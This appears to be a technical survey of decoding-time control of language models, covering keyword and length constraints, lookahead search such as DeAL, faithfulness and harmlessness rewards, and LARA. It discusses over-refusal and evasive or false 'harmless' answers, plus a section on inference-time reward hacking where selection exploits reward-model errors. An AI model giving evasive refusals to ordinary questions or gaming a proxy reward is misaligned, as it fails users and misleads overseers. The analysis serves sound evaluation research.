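The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones follow such requests far better. For keywords, the closest comparison is *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025), which tested 36 models on sets of four words from CommonGen. With prompting alone, the best model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, covered 98.9% of the words, slightly more than GPT-2 did with A\*esque. The eight-billion-parameter version covered only 72.1%. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) found that older prompted models, such as Falcon and Llama 2, nearly always include at least one keyword but much less often include them all.

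Long lists have also become manageable. In July 2025, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, and the best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. Less than a year later, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported repeating the test with newer models that included all 500. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when given 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half when given 2,000. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, but the test is easy to repeat because a program only has to look for exact words.

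The order of the words is harder to control. Sakai and colleagues also asked models to use the four words in a given order, and tested all 24 orders of each set. The largest Llama model did this in 74.4% of cases, and most models did much worse. A\*esque couldn't help because its clauses don't test position, but DeAL accepts any function as its heuristic. A natural choice would be to count the keywords that have appeared in the right order.

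Models keep within a maximum length more reliably than they match an exact one. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. Scores are out of 100 and fall as the text departs from the requested length. For "at most" requests, 19 models scored above 90. For "equal to" requests, only three reached 60, the score for a text about 10% too short or 26% too long. Zhang and colleagues found that models can't accurately tell how many words they have written.

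The same gap appears in very short answers from 2026 models. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 short tasks, asking for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, any length from 8 to 12 words, or a given keyword exactly once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models tested on all three requirements.

| Model | Exact length | 8 to 12 words | Keyword exactly once |
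|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.3 | 97.0 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7 | 73.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7 | 97.0 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 36.3 | 92.0 | 73.7 |
| Mistral Small | 24.7 | 76.7 | 62.3 |

Two stronger models were tested only on exact length. Claude Opus 4.8 got 82.3% right, and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, got 62.7%. Most misses are small, with answers off by 0.71 words on average across the eleven models in the main analysis. Several ordinary models can now easily meet a length range like the ten-word limit in DeAL's test, but meeting an exact length is still not easy.

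The keyword results are much lower than the 98.9% on CommonGen, but the task is different. The words in each CommonGen set belong to one everyday scene, while the keyword here does not occur in the question and may not fit a short answer. The answer must also contain the keyword exactly once and in the exact form given, though most failures come from leaving it out.

The wording of a request also affects compliance. When Zhan and colleagues replaced "Answer using exactly N words" with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the share of exact-length answers fell from 49.5% to 28.9%. A heuristic that counts words isn't affected by the wording, but the prompt still influences which candidates the heuristic scores.

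Models have the most trouble when many different requirements apply at once. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules always applied: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of essays with ten rules, 75% with twenty and 24% with forty. With eighty rules it failed all 160 attempts, and the best of the other four models succeeded 2% of the time.

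The success rate drops more steeply than it would if errors were independent. A 94% success rate with ten rules corresponds to 99.4% per rule, and at that rate 77% of essays would meet forty rules. Presumably the rules interfere with each other, which also explains why models can include 500 words in a report, where there was no length limit and no forbidden words, and still fail here.

### Where a search could still help

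For a single requirement, the baseline is to check each finished text with a program and generate another if it fails. If half of all attempts have the right length and the attempts are independent, four attempts will produce at least one correct text 94% of the time. This takes far less computation than running several lookaheads at every token. In practice, failures tend to cluster on difficult items, so the success rate would be lower, but retrying is so simple that a developer should measure how well it works before building a search.

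Lookahead is still well suited to exact length requirements. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini was asked to name the capital of France in five words and wrote "The capital of France is Paris.", which has six. "France's capital city is Paris" would have fitted, but the decoder has to choose that wording at the first word. A check on the unfinished text would detect the problem only after "is", when no good ending remains. A lookahead from "The" detects it immediately, and the program does the counting that the model can't do reliably. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* offers an alternative that needs less computation, in which the prompt makes the model write countdown markers so that the count is visible in the text.

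 This 2025 method needs no access to the model's probabilities, but a program has to remove the markers afterwards.

Long lists of mixed rules offer the most room for improvement. With forty rules, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeds 24% of the time, so ten independent attempts would usually include an essay that meets them all. With eighty rules, retrying would not work, and neither would a search with an all-or-nothing heuristic, because no lookahead would meet every rule. The decoder would need to score each lookahead by the number of rules it meets. It could also handle the simplest rules outside the search by blocking forbidden words and inserting the prescribed first word and closing sentence, which would leave only the required words and the length to the lookahead.

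Small models that run on local hardware are another candidate for lookahead search. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters used the given keywords in 90% of cases and avoided forbidden ones in 82%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 99% on both. Blocking tokens prevents forbidden words without any lookahead. Some decoders can guarantee that required words appear by using a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model that allows exact calculations about future words. Counting is a weakness of larger models too. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed 98% of requests to include keywords but only 73% of requests about the number of sentences.

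For all of these uses, a lookahead decoder needs the model's next-token probabilities at every step. When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, no provider of closed models offered these in full. Developers can add lookahead search to any model whose weights they have, but with a closed model they usually have to state the requirement clearly in the prompt, check the output and try again if it fails.

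## Steering towards faithful, harmless and helpful text

Unlike a word count, a score for faithfulness, harmlessness or helpfulness usually comes from a trained model, which can be wrong. A decoder that uses such a model as its heuristic will find some texts that are good and others that the model overrates. Both get high scores, so checking whether the search worked requires a second evaluator that the search did not use.

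### Faithful summaries

Wan and colleagues compared lookahead with reranking, using automatic metrics and human annotators. Both methods use beam search with a width of ten and a summarisation model with 406 million parameters. Reranking scores the ten finished summaries for faithfulness and keeps the best, while lookahead generates a complete trial summary from each candidate token and scores it.

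The lookahead uses only BS-Fact, which matches each token of the summary with the most similar token in the source and averages the similarities. Reranking uses a weighted combination of several metrics, with weights fitted to human judgements. Wan and colleagues chose a combination because ranking by a single metric often overfits that metric and lowers scores on the others.

In the table, DAE detects errors, so lower scores are better. QuestEval compares answers drawn from the source with answers drawn from the summary. The last column gives the percentage of summaries in which human annotators found no factual error.

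| Dataset and method | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE | QuestEval | No error, by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, beam search | 89.5 | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 | 43.5 |
| XSum, with reranking | 89.8 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 | 49.5 |
| XSum, with lookahead | 90.8 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 39.2 | 56.5 |
| XSum, with both | 90.8 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 41.9 | – |
| CNN/DM, beam search | 94.2 | 84.2 | 3.3 | 60.0 | 98.0 |
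| CNN/DM, with reranking | 94.3 | 90.3 | 1.9 | 62.6 | 98.5 |
| CNN/DM, with lookahead | 95.3 | 86.1 | 1.7 | 61.8 | 98.5 |
| CNN/DM, with both | 95.3 | 91.7 | 1.1 | 63.7 | – |

On XSum, reranking scores 17 points higher than lookahead on FactCC but 7 points lower with human annotators. The reranker's combined score uses the same metrics as the table, so a high FactCC score partly reflects that selection. Lookahead used only BS-Fact, so the other three metrics are a fairer test of it. Lookahead improved on beam search according to the annotators, DAE and QuestEval, but its FactCC score is almost the same as beam search's.

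The annotators rated summaries of 200 articles per dataset, and the majority of three ratings decided each summary's label. On XSum, lookahead produced 26 more error-free summaries than beam search, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. It produced 14 more than reranking, or about 1.4 standard errors, so its advantage over reranking is much less certain. On CNN/DM, almost all beam search summaries were already error-free, and the other methods each produced only one more.

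A search can raise BS-Fact scores by copying, because a sentence taken from the source matches it almost perfectly, whether or not it belongs in a summary. Lookahead made the XSum summaries only slightly more extractive. Abstractiveness fell by 7% in relative terms, while the share of error-free summaries rose by 30%. Adding an abstractiveness score to the heuristic recovered some of the lost abstractiveness but slightly reduced faithfulness.

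The copied material also seems to have been worth including. Annotators picked the most and least informative of five summaries of each article, and each method's score was its share of "most" votes minus its share of "least" votes. Lookahead scored 17.7 on XSum and 31.0 on CNN/DM, compared with 1.8 and 8.5 for beam search. However, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 37.1 to 35.3 on XSum. Wan and colleagues point to earlier work in which over 70% of reference summaries contained content that the source did not support, and a summary that leaves out such content overlaps less with the reference.

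### Reward models for an assistant

Huang and colleagues use the same kind of search to make an assistant's answers harmless and helpful. Their heuristics are three reward models, each fine-tuned from a language model with only 125 million parameters. The training data come from HH-RLHF, a collection of paired answers in which people marked the more helpful or the more harmless one. The researchers trained one model on the harmlessness pairs, one on the helpfulness pairs and a joint one on both.

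Reward models usually learn from such pairs through the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. If A scores two points more than B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 88%. Adding a hundred points to every score would change none of these probabilities, so the training never fixes a score that means "safe". When every candidate leads to a harmful answer, one of them still has the highest reward, and the decoder will choose it unless the log-probabilities tip the balance.

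The main experiment used MPT-7B-instruct. HarmfulQ consists entirely of malicious requests, while HH-RLHF has separate test prompts for harmlessness and helpfulness. Human annotators judged the answers, so the evaluation was independent of all three reward models. The table gives the share of answers they accepted, as reported in the version of the paper posted in 2024. The safety prompt is an instruction to be friendly, responsible and careful. The reranking rows show the results of applying a reward model to the finished answers from beam search.

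| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Beam search, harmlessness reranking | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Beam search, helpfulness reranking | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

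Every number in the table is a multiple of 1/30, so each test probably used 30 answers. If so, all 30 of DeAL's answers on HarmfulQ were harmless, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 100% for its true rate of harmless answers. With the safety prompt, 19 of 30 were harmless, with an interval of 46% to 78%. DeAL's advantage on HarmfulQ is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its true rate could still be as high as one harmful answer in ten.

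DeAL with the joint reward has a smaller lead over the safety prompt on two of the three tests. It leads by seven answers on the HH-RLHF harmlessness prompts, a little under two standard errors, and by two answers on the helpfulness prompts, which is no evidence of a difference. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that it significantly outperforms the safety prompt on all three tests.

A decoder that refused every request would also score 1.00 on HarmfulQ, because every question in the test should be refused. The helpfulness column helps detect this by measuring how often answers to ordinary prompts were helpful. With the harmlessness reward alone, only 23% were, fewer than with no guidance. With the joint reward, the decoder still scored 1.00 on HarmfulQ and 67% of its answers to ordinary prompts were helpful, so it was not simply refusing every request.

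Even so, some answers that count as "harmless" are poor. One published example asks whether some people have a particular sexual preference. The unguided model correctly answered yes, while DeAL with the joint reward falsely answered "I don't think so." Other guided answers are evasions, such as "I don't know. I'm not a psychologist." A binary label does not separate these replies from a clear refusal that gives a reason. A more informative test would count refusals, evasions and false statements separately, and would include innocent questions that sound dangerous.

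### Why early guidance can beat late reranking

Reranking had almost no effect on HarmfulQ. Replacing the harmlessness reward with the helpfulness reward changed the result of each test by only one or two answers, whereas in DeAL the same replacement cut the number of harmless answers on HarmfulQ from 30 to 6. The finished answers from beam search were probably too similar for reranking to make much difference with any reward model.

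Suppose a model given a malicious request starts to comply with probability 0.95 and starts to refuse with probability 0.05. Because the refusal starts out 19 times less probable, beam search may keep only compliant answers that differ in their later words, and a reranker can then choose only the least harmful of them. DeAL generates a lookahead from the first token of the refusal if that token is among the k most probable. If the reward model scores the refusal one point higher than compliance, DeAL ranks the refusal first at any heuristic weight above ln 19, or about 2.9. If the decoder starts to comply anyway, it has another chance to switch to a refusal at each later token.

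Beam search can also lose a good answer that the unguided model would have given. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help with oily skin and agrees to try the products suggested so far. The unguided model recommended a gentle face wash and a moisturiser, which had the highest helpfulness reward. Beam search with helpfulness reranking returned "Good luck!" The better answer was presumably missing from the beam, since the reranker would otherwise have picked it. DeAL with the joint reward gave the same recommendation as the unguided model.

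These comparisons don't show that early guidance is better for the same amount of computation. With five candidates per step, a 50-token answer requires 250 trial continuations, far more text than a reranker has to score. A stronger baseline would be best-of-N with independent samples, which vary more than the candidates in a beam. If the model refuses 5% of the time, ten samples include at least one refusal 40% of the time, and fifty samples do 92% of the time.

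### Guidance during training and during decoding

The usual way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers earn higher rewards. Huang and colleagues compared RLHF with DeAL on Dolly-v2-3B, a smaller model, using the same joint reward model for both.

| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|
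| Neither | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| RLHF, joint reward | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| RLHF and DeAL, joint reward | 0.93 | 0.70 |

If each test again had 30 answers, RLHF leads DeAL by five answers on helpfulness, and the two differ by one on harmlessness. The helpfulness lead is about 1.3 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Candidate starvation may also contribute, because DeAL, unlike RLHF, doesn't change which tokens are probable.

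Combining RLHF with DeAL gave 28 harmless answers out of 30 without reducing helpfulness. RLHF gives the search better candidates, and the search can catch some harmful answers that remain after training. Because RLHF also leaves less to correct, adding DeAL raised harmlessness by 13 points after RLHF, compared with 50 points for the model without it. A model already trained to refuse malicious requests will probably see a gain closer to 13 points.

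Under a simple attack, annotators judged 73% of answers harmless with DeAL and 20% with a safety prompt, though in this test they counted only directly usable harmful information as harm. Whoever controls decoding can also use it to push a model against its trained behaviour.

If training and search use the same reward model, neither can correct the other's errors. When the joint reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, RLHF makes such answers more common and the search then favors them. Huang and colleagues' reward models have about 1/56 as many parameters as MPT-7B, and two of the three tests use prompts from the same collection as the training data. Only the third, HarmfulQ, uses other kinds of prompts, which are a harder test for such small models.

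### When the reward rises and quality falls

When scores are imperfect, picking the highest of many favours answers that have been scored too high. If a hundred answers are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average, compared with 1.5 for ten answers. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

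An inflated score is harmless if the chosen answer is still at least as good as the rest. Trouble starts when the answers with the very highest scores are worse than those slightly below them. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this case for best-of-N. They replace each reward by its percentile u among the model's own answers, so that a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers then has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its expected true quality is

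Q(n) = ∫ q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1,

where q(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u. As n grows, the density piles up near u = 1, and the result depends more and more on the few answers that the reward model likes best.

Suppose, for example, that true quality equals the percentile up to 0.95 and that the top 5% are worthless answers that the reward model overrates. The integral is then n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

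| Number of answers | Average percentile of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The guiding reward improves in every row, but true quality peaks at four answers. From fourteen answers on, selection does worse than taking a single answer at random. With fifty answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one comes from the worthless 5%, in which case selection picks a worthless answer.

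Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-N meets, true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. They describe this as the inevitability of reward hacking, which overstates the result, because the theorem also allows quality to keep rising forever. But once true quality has risen and begun to fall, stronger selection will not make it rise again, so a developer can look for the best setting by increasing the strength until quality drops.

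They tested this by training reward models of 44 million parameters on preferences from a separate reward model, AlpacaRM, whose scores they treated as the ground truth. A model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, as the small reward model selected from more answers, the AlpacaRM score of its selections rose and then fell, and the fall could not be detected from the small model's own scores.

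One remedy is soft best-of-N, which relies less on the reward. It draws one of the answers at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, instead of always keeping the top one. The developer chooses the rate of growth. In a simulation where the reward was misleading only for the top 5% of answers, the best rate gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N when there were around fifty or more answers to choose from. To find this rate, the developer needs a sample of answers scored by both the guiding reward and a trusted judge, but only has to do this once.

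AlpacaRM is itself a fallible model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead checked solutions to reasoning problems against the correct answers, a measure that is harder to exploit. A three-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 solutions to each problem, and a reward model selected one. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and BBH-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks. Each entry gives the highest percentage of correct answers reached with any number of solutions, followed by the percentage with 512.

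| Solutions chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model minus a penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BBH-Hard, the reward model ended up choosing a correct solution less than 2% of the time. Yu and colleagues penalize solutions unlike those the language model usually writes, on the idea that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything it has learned from. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical solutions. This network predicts poorly on unusual solutions, so they multiply its error by a weight and subtract the result from the reward.

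The penalty helps on all three benchmarks, even though the second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. Surprisingly, the penalty alone works better than combining it with the reward on MATH-500 and BBH-Hard. Used alone, it picks the most typical solution and ignores the reward. Typical solutions are often correct in mathematics, but in open-ended writing the same penalty could discard good answers for being unusual.

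### Checking a search with a separate judge

Both studies select among complete, independent answers, so their numbers don't carry over directly to lookahead search. In a lookahead decoder, the log-probability term and the restriction to the k most probable tokens should keep the text closer to what the model would normally write. But each step builds on the previous winner, so the search can gradually move towards an error in the reward model that independent samples would rarely hit. Under DeAL's rule, the winning reward never falls when greedy lookaheads run to the end of the text, so the text can get worse without any drop in the reward guiding the search.

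A developer can find where the search goes too far by decoding the same prompts with increasing heuristic weights or numbers of candidates and having a separate judge score each set of answers. If the guiding reward keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the search is exploiting errors in the reward, and the best setting is the one just before the fall. The final measurement should use new prompts, because the setting was chosen for its high score on the original ones, and that score may be partly due to noise.

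The judge must be able to detect the faults that the search introduces. A second reward model trained on the same preference data may share the first one's bias towards long answers or polite refusals, so both scores would rise together. FactCC had a different problem in the XSum experiment, where it missed most of an improvement that people could see. In Huang and colleagues' length experiment, agreement between the human annotator and ChatGPT on the summaries was below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. ChatGPT was therefore a poor substitute for the annotator, even though it had no part in guiding the search.

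A developer should compare an automatic judge's scores with human ratings before relying on them, using a sample that includes answers from the strongest search setting. The scores may match human ratings on ordinary answers but still be wrong on the unusual ones that a strong search finds.

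## Combining hard constraints with soft rewards

A shop's assistant may have to write product descriptions that contain two given keywords and are also harmless. The keyword test gives 0 or 1, the harmlessness model gives a graded score, and the language model gives a log-probability. The decoder combines these three numbers to pick one text, and the rule for combining them determines whether a very harmless text without the keywords can beat an acceptably harmless one that has them.

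Suppose the decoder has three texts to choose from, with invented numbers:

| Text | Log-probability | Constraint met | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | yes | 0.2 |
| B | −8 | no | 0.9 |
| C | −13 | yes | 0.8 |

The simplest rule adds everything up:

score = log P + v · R + w · C

Here R is the harmlessness, C is 1 if the text meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, v is the reward weight and w is the constraint weight. With v = 6, text A scores −8.8 + w, text B scores −2.6 and text C scores −8.2 + w, so text C outscores B only when w exceeds 5.6. Texts A and C both meet the constraint, so w doesn't affect the choice between them. Text C's harmlessness is 0.6 higher than A's and its log-probability is 3 lower, so it outscores A when v exceeds 5.

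A weighted sum is one of several possible rules. In the table, a valid text is one that meets the hard constraint.

| Rule | Result for A, B and C | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 3 | B | no other candidate is at least as good on every count and better on one |
| Large penalty, w = 20 | C | a valid candidate wins if there is one and w is large enough |
| Filter first, then rank by log P + 6R | C | a valid candidate wins if there is one |
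| Filter first, then take the most probable text with R of at least 0.5 | C | the winner meets both limits if any candidate does |
| Sample from the valid texts, favouring high reward | C 65% of the time, A 35% | every sampled text is valid |

These guarantees cover only the candidates the decoder has and the scores it receives.

### How large the penalty must be

Write S for log P + v · R, the score without the constraint. A failing candidate beats a valid one if its S is higher by more than w. The best valid candidate therefore wins whenever

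w > (highest S among failing candidates) − (highest S among valid candidates).

In the example this is −2.6 − (−8.2) = 5.6. A developer has to set w before seeing the candidates, and so needs an upper bound on a failing candidate's lead. If the candidates' log-probabilities differ by at most D and R lies between 0 and 1, that bound is D + v. Here D is 5 and v is 6, so any w above 11 is safe. This is about twice what the example requires, because the bound allows for a harmlessness lead of 1 and B leads C by only 0.1.

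D is difficult to handle because it has no natural limit. NeuroLogic's clause penalty works with a weight of 1 because it is set against plain probabilities, but log-probabilities can differ by any amount. If the most probable next token has probability 0.99 and the tenth has 0.00001, their log-probabilities differ by 11.5.

Filtering first removes the need for a bound:

```
choose(candidates):
    valid = the candidates that meet the constraint
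    pool  = valid if there are any, otherwise all candidates
    return the candidate in pool with the highest log P + v · R
```

This gives the same result as a penalty of unlimited size, and leaves one weight fewer to tune.

A lookahead decoder evaluates C on a trial continuation, not on the finished text. A candidate whose lookahead lacks a keyword may still lead to a valid text, so a decoder that keeps several prefixes shouldn't permanently discard it. If the decoder keeps a single prefix and runs greedy lookaheads to the end of the text, then once the selected candidate's lookahead satisfies C, the finished text will too, because the next step can always continue that lookahead.

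A weighted sum gives the same protection if w is at least v times the range of R. After a lookahead has passed, any competing lookahead starts with a less probable token, so it can score higher only through its reward. For the first passing lookahead to be chosen, however, w may also need to offset a difference in log-probability.

### Different scales and lengths

The effect of v, like that of DeAL's heuristic weight, depends on the scale of the reward. A weight of 6 can change the score by at most 6 points if R runs from 0 to 1, but by 120 if it runs from −10 to 10. To correct for this, a developer can score a few hundred ordinary outputs and divide each reward by the standard deviation of those scores. It is better to calculate the standard deviation once than at every step, because when all the candidates at a step are almost equally harmless, rescaling would make meaningless differences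 count as much as real ones.

Log-probability favors short texts because each additional token lowers it. If texts A, B and C have 10, 8 and 13 tokens, each averages −1 per token, and B leads in log-probability only because it is shorter. When the decoder divides log-probability by length, A scores 0.2 + w, B scores 4.4 and C scores 3.8 + w, so C now overtakes B at w = 0.6. This correction can matter a great deal for an assistant, since a ten-token refusal would otherwise start 90 points ahead of a hundred-token answer if both averaged −1 per token. But it changes the scale, so the developer has to tune v and w again.

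Within a step of DeAL all candidates have the same length, so the problem arises mainly when a program ranks finished texts.

### Requirements that conflict

Filtering by keywords gives the keyword test absolute priority over harmlessness. If text C didn't exist, the decoder would return A, with a harmlessness of 0.2, and reject B, with 0.9. For most assistants, harmlessness should take priority. Setting a minimum harmlessness score prevents the decoder from returning texts like A, but then there may be no text that meets both requirements, and the developer has to decide what the program does in that case. It could refuse, ask the user for other keywords, or drop requirements in a fixed order.

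A weighted sum hides this decision because it always returns an output. If someone asks for a ten-word summary containing twelve different keywords, C is 0 for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. The output looks normal but fails the test. The program should therefore test the finished text and report any failure, whichever rule it used.

### DeAL's weight sweep

Huang and colleagues tested a weighted sum of the soft rewards from DeAL's separate harmlessness and helpfulness models, shifting the weight in steps from harmlessness to helpfulness. The entries are again the shares of answers that annotators accepted, and the first and last rows are the earlier single-reward results.

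| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 (as printed) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The fourth row is probably a misprint for 0.25 and 0.75, since the weights in every other row add up to 1 and the published examples use 0.75.

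Harmlessness on HarmfulQ falls from 1.00 to 0.20 across the sweep, while helpfulness rises from 0.23 to 0.77. The trend is clear even with about 30 answers per test. The weights give a user control without retraining, as Huang and colleagues intended. But none of the mixtures does as well as the joint reward model, which scored 1.00 on HarmfulQ and 0.67 on helpfulness, compared with 0.43 on HarmfulQ for the mixture with the same helpfulness. Perhaps each separate model gives unreliable scores on the kind of prompt missing from its training data.

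The examples also show that the same weight has different effects on different prompts. Once harmlessness had half the weight, the model responded to a question about how to buy stolen goods by saying that it is illegal. When asked about the benefits of joining a neo-Nazi organisation, it still listed some at that weight and declined only when the weight reached three quarters. A developer who picks a weight therefore doesn't know how safe the model's answers will be.

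DeAL's design allows combining a keyword or length constraint with a harmlessness reward, but Huang and colleagues did not test this combination in their 2024 experiments.

### Sampling from the valid texts

Always taking the top score is a poor way to get many different texts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the example of generating test files for the database program SQLite, where the files should exercise as many parts of the program as possible. A decoder can instead sample from the distribution

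π(y) ∝ P(y) · C(y) · exp(v · R(y)).

This is the reward-tilted target of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues multiplied by one more factor, C(y), which gives every failing text zero probability. Of the three texts above, B gets zero, and A and C get 35% and 65%, in proportion to e^(−8.8) and e^(−8.2). Without the reward, valid texts would keep their relative probabilities from the model.

Rejection sampling produces this distribution exactly. The program draws complete texts, discards those that break a constraint, and keeps a valid one with probability exp(v · (R − 1)), assuming R is at most 1. With v = 6, it would keep text C 30% of the time and text A 0.8% of the time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of draws has no upper limit. If one text in a thousand is valid, the program needs a thousand draws on average to find one, which it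 may then discard based on its reward.

Blocking invalid tokens one at a time is much faster but gives a different distribution. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) aims to reduce this bias. Suppose a model begins a text with X 90% of the time and with Y 10% of the time, and 1% of the continuations after X are valid, compared with 90% after Y. Among valid texts, 91% begin with Y. A decoder that only blocks tokens still begins with X 90% of the time, because X breaks no rule, and then has to force an unlikely ending. Correcting this requires an estimate of what share of continuations will be valid, which a lookahead can provide.

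Sequential Monte Carlo lies between the two. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses it to combine several constraints in one target distribution, and reports that it is an order of magnitude more efficient than methods that operate only on complete texts. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) writes the target as the model's probability times a "potential", which can be any non-negative function of the text. A potential of zero for invalid texts and exp(v · R) for valid ones gives the distribution above. With finitely many particles, the result is approximate, and if every particle breaks the constraint, the method has no valid text to return.

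### A threshold instead of a weight

Maximising a weighted sum of rewards cannot select some compromises. Suppose three answers have harmlessness and helpfulness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If the weights add up to 1, the third answer always scores 0.45, while at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the third. Maximising helpfulness among answers with a harmlessness of at least 0.4 does select it.

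*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) builds a decoder, SITAlign, on this idea. SITAlign borrows from Herbert Simon's theory that people often look for options that are good enough on most counts and maximise only what matters most. To choose a threshold, the researchers sampled answers from a seven-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 judge them. The harmlessness reward ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. At each step, SITAlign estimates every reward for ten candidate tokens from trial continuations and computes a new weight for each threshold. Each threshold applies to the average over possible next tokens, so the token the decoder draws can still fall below it.

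On one safety dataset, GPT-4 judged SITAlign 22.3% better on helpfulness than a decoder that used a weighted sum of rewards, but the weighted-sum decoder did better on harmlessness. The two methods may have only balanced helpfulness and harmlessness differently. A fairer test would adjust the weights until both methods were equally harmless, then compare their helpfulness.

### LARA: computing the weight from a budget

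*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, finds one weight for all prompts. Their method, LARA, needs a reward model r for helpfulness, a cost model c for harmfulness and a budget τ for the average cost. It starts from the problem of finding the distribution π over responses that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ P), subject to E[c] ≤ τ.

KL measures how far π departs from the model's own distribution P, and β sets how much each departure costs. A Lagrange multiplier m turns the limit into a price per unit of harm. (The paper writes λ, but here λ is the heuristic weight.) For any fixed m, the best distribution is

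π_m(y) ∝ P(y) · exp((r(y) − m · c(y)) / β).

This is the reward-tilted distribution again, with r − m · c as the reward. Only the number m remains to be found. The right value minimises

g(m) = β · E[log E exp((r − m · c) / β)] + m · τ,

where the inner average is over the model's responses to a prompt and the outer one is over prompts. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost under π_m, so g reaches its minimum where the cost equals the budget. Raising m never raises the average cost, which means a binary search can find the value. If the cost is already within budget at m = 0, the multiplier stays at zero.

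Suppose a prompt has two answers that are equally probable before the reward is applied. One is harmful but more helpful, with r = 2 and c = 1, and the other is safe, with r = 1 and c = 0. With β = 1 and no penalty on harm, π produces the harmful answer 73% of the time. To limit the expected value of c to 0.2, the penalty m must lower that probability, 1 / (1 + exp(m − 1)), to 0.2, which gives m = 1 + ln 4, or about 2.39.

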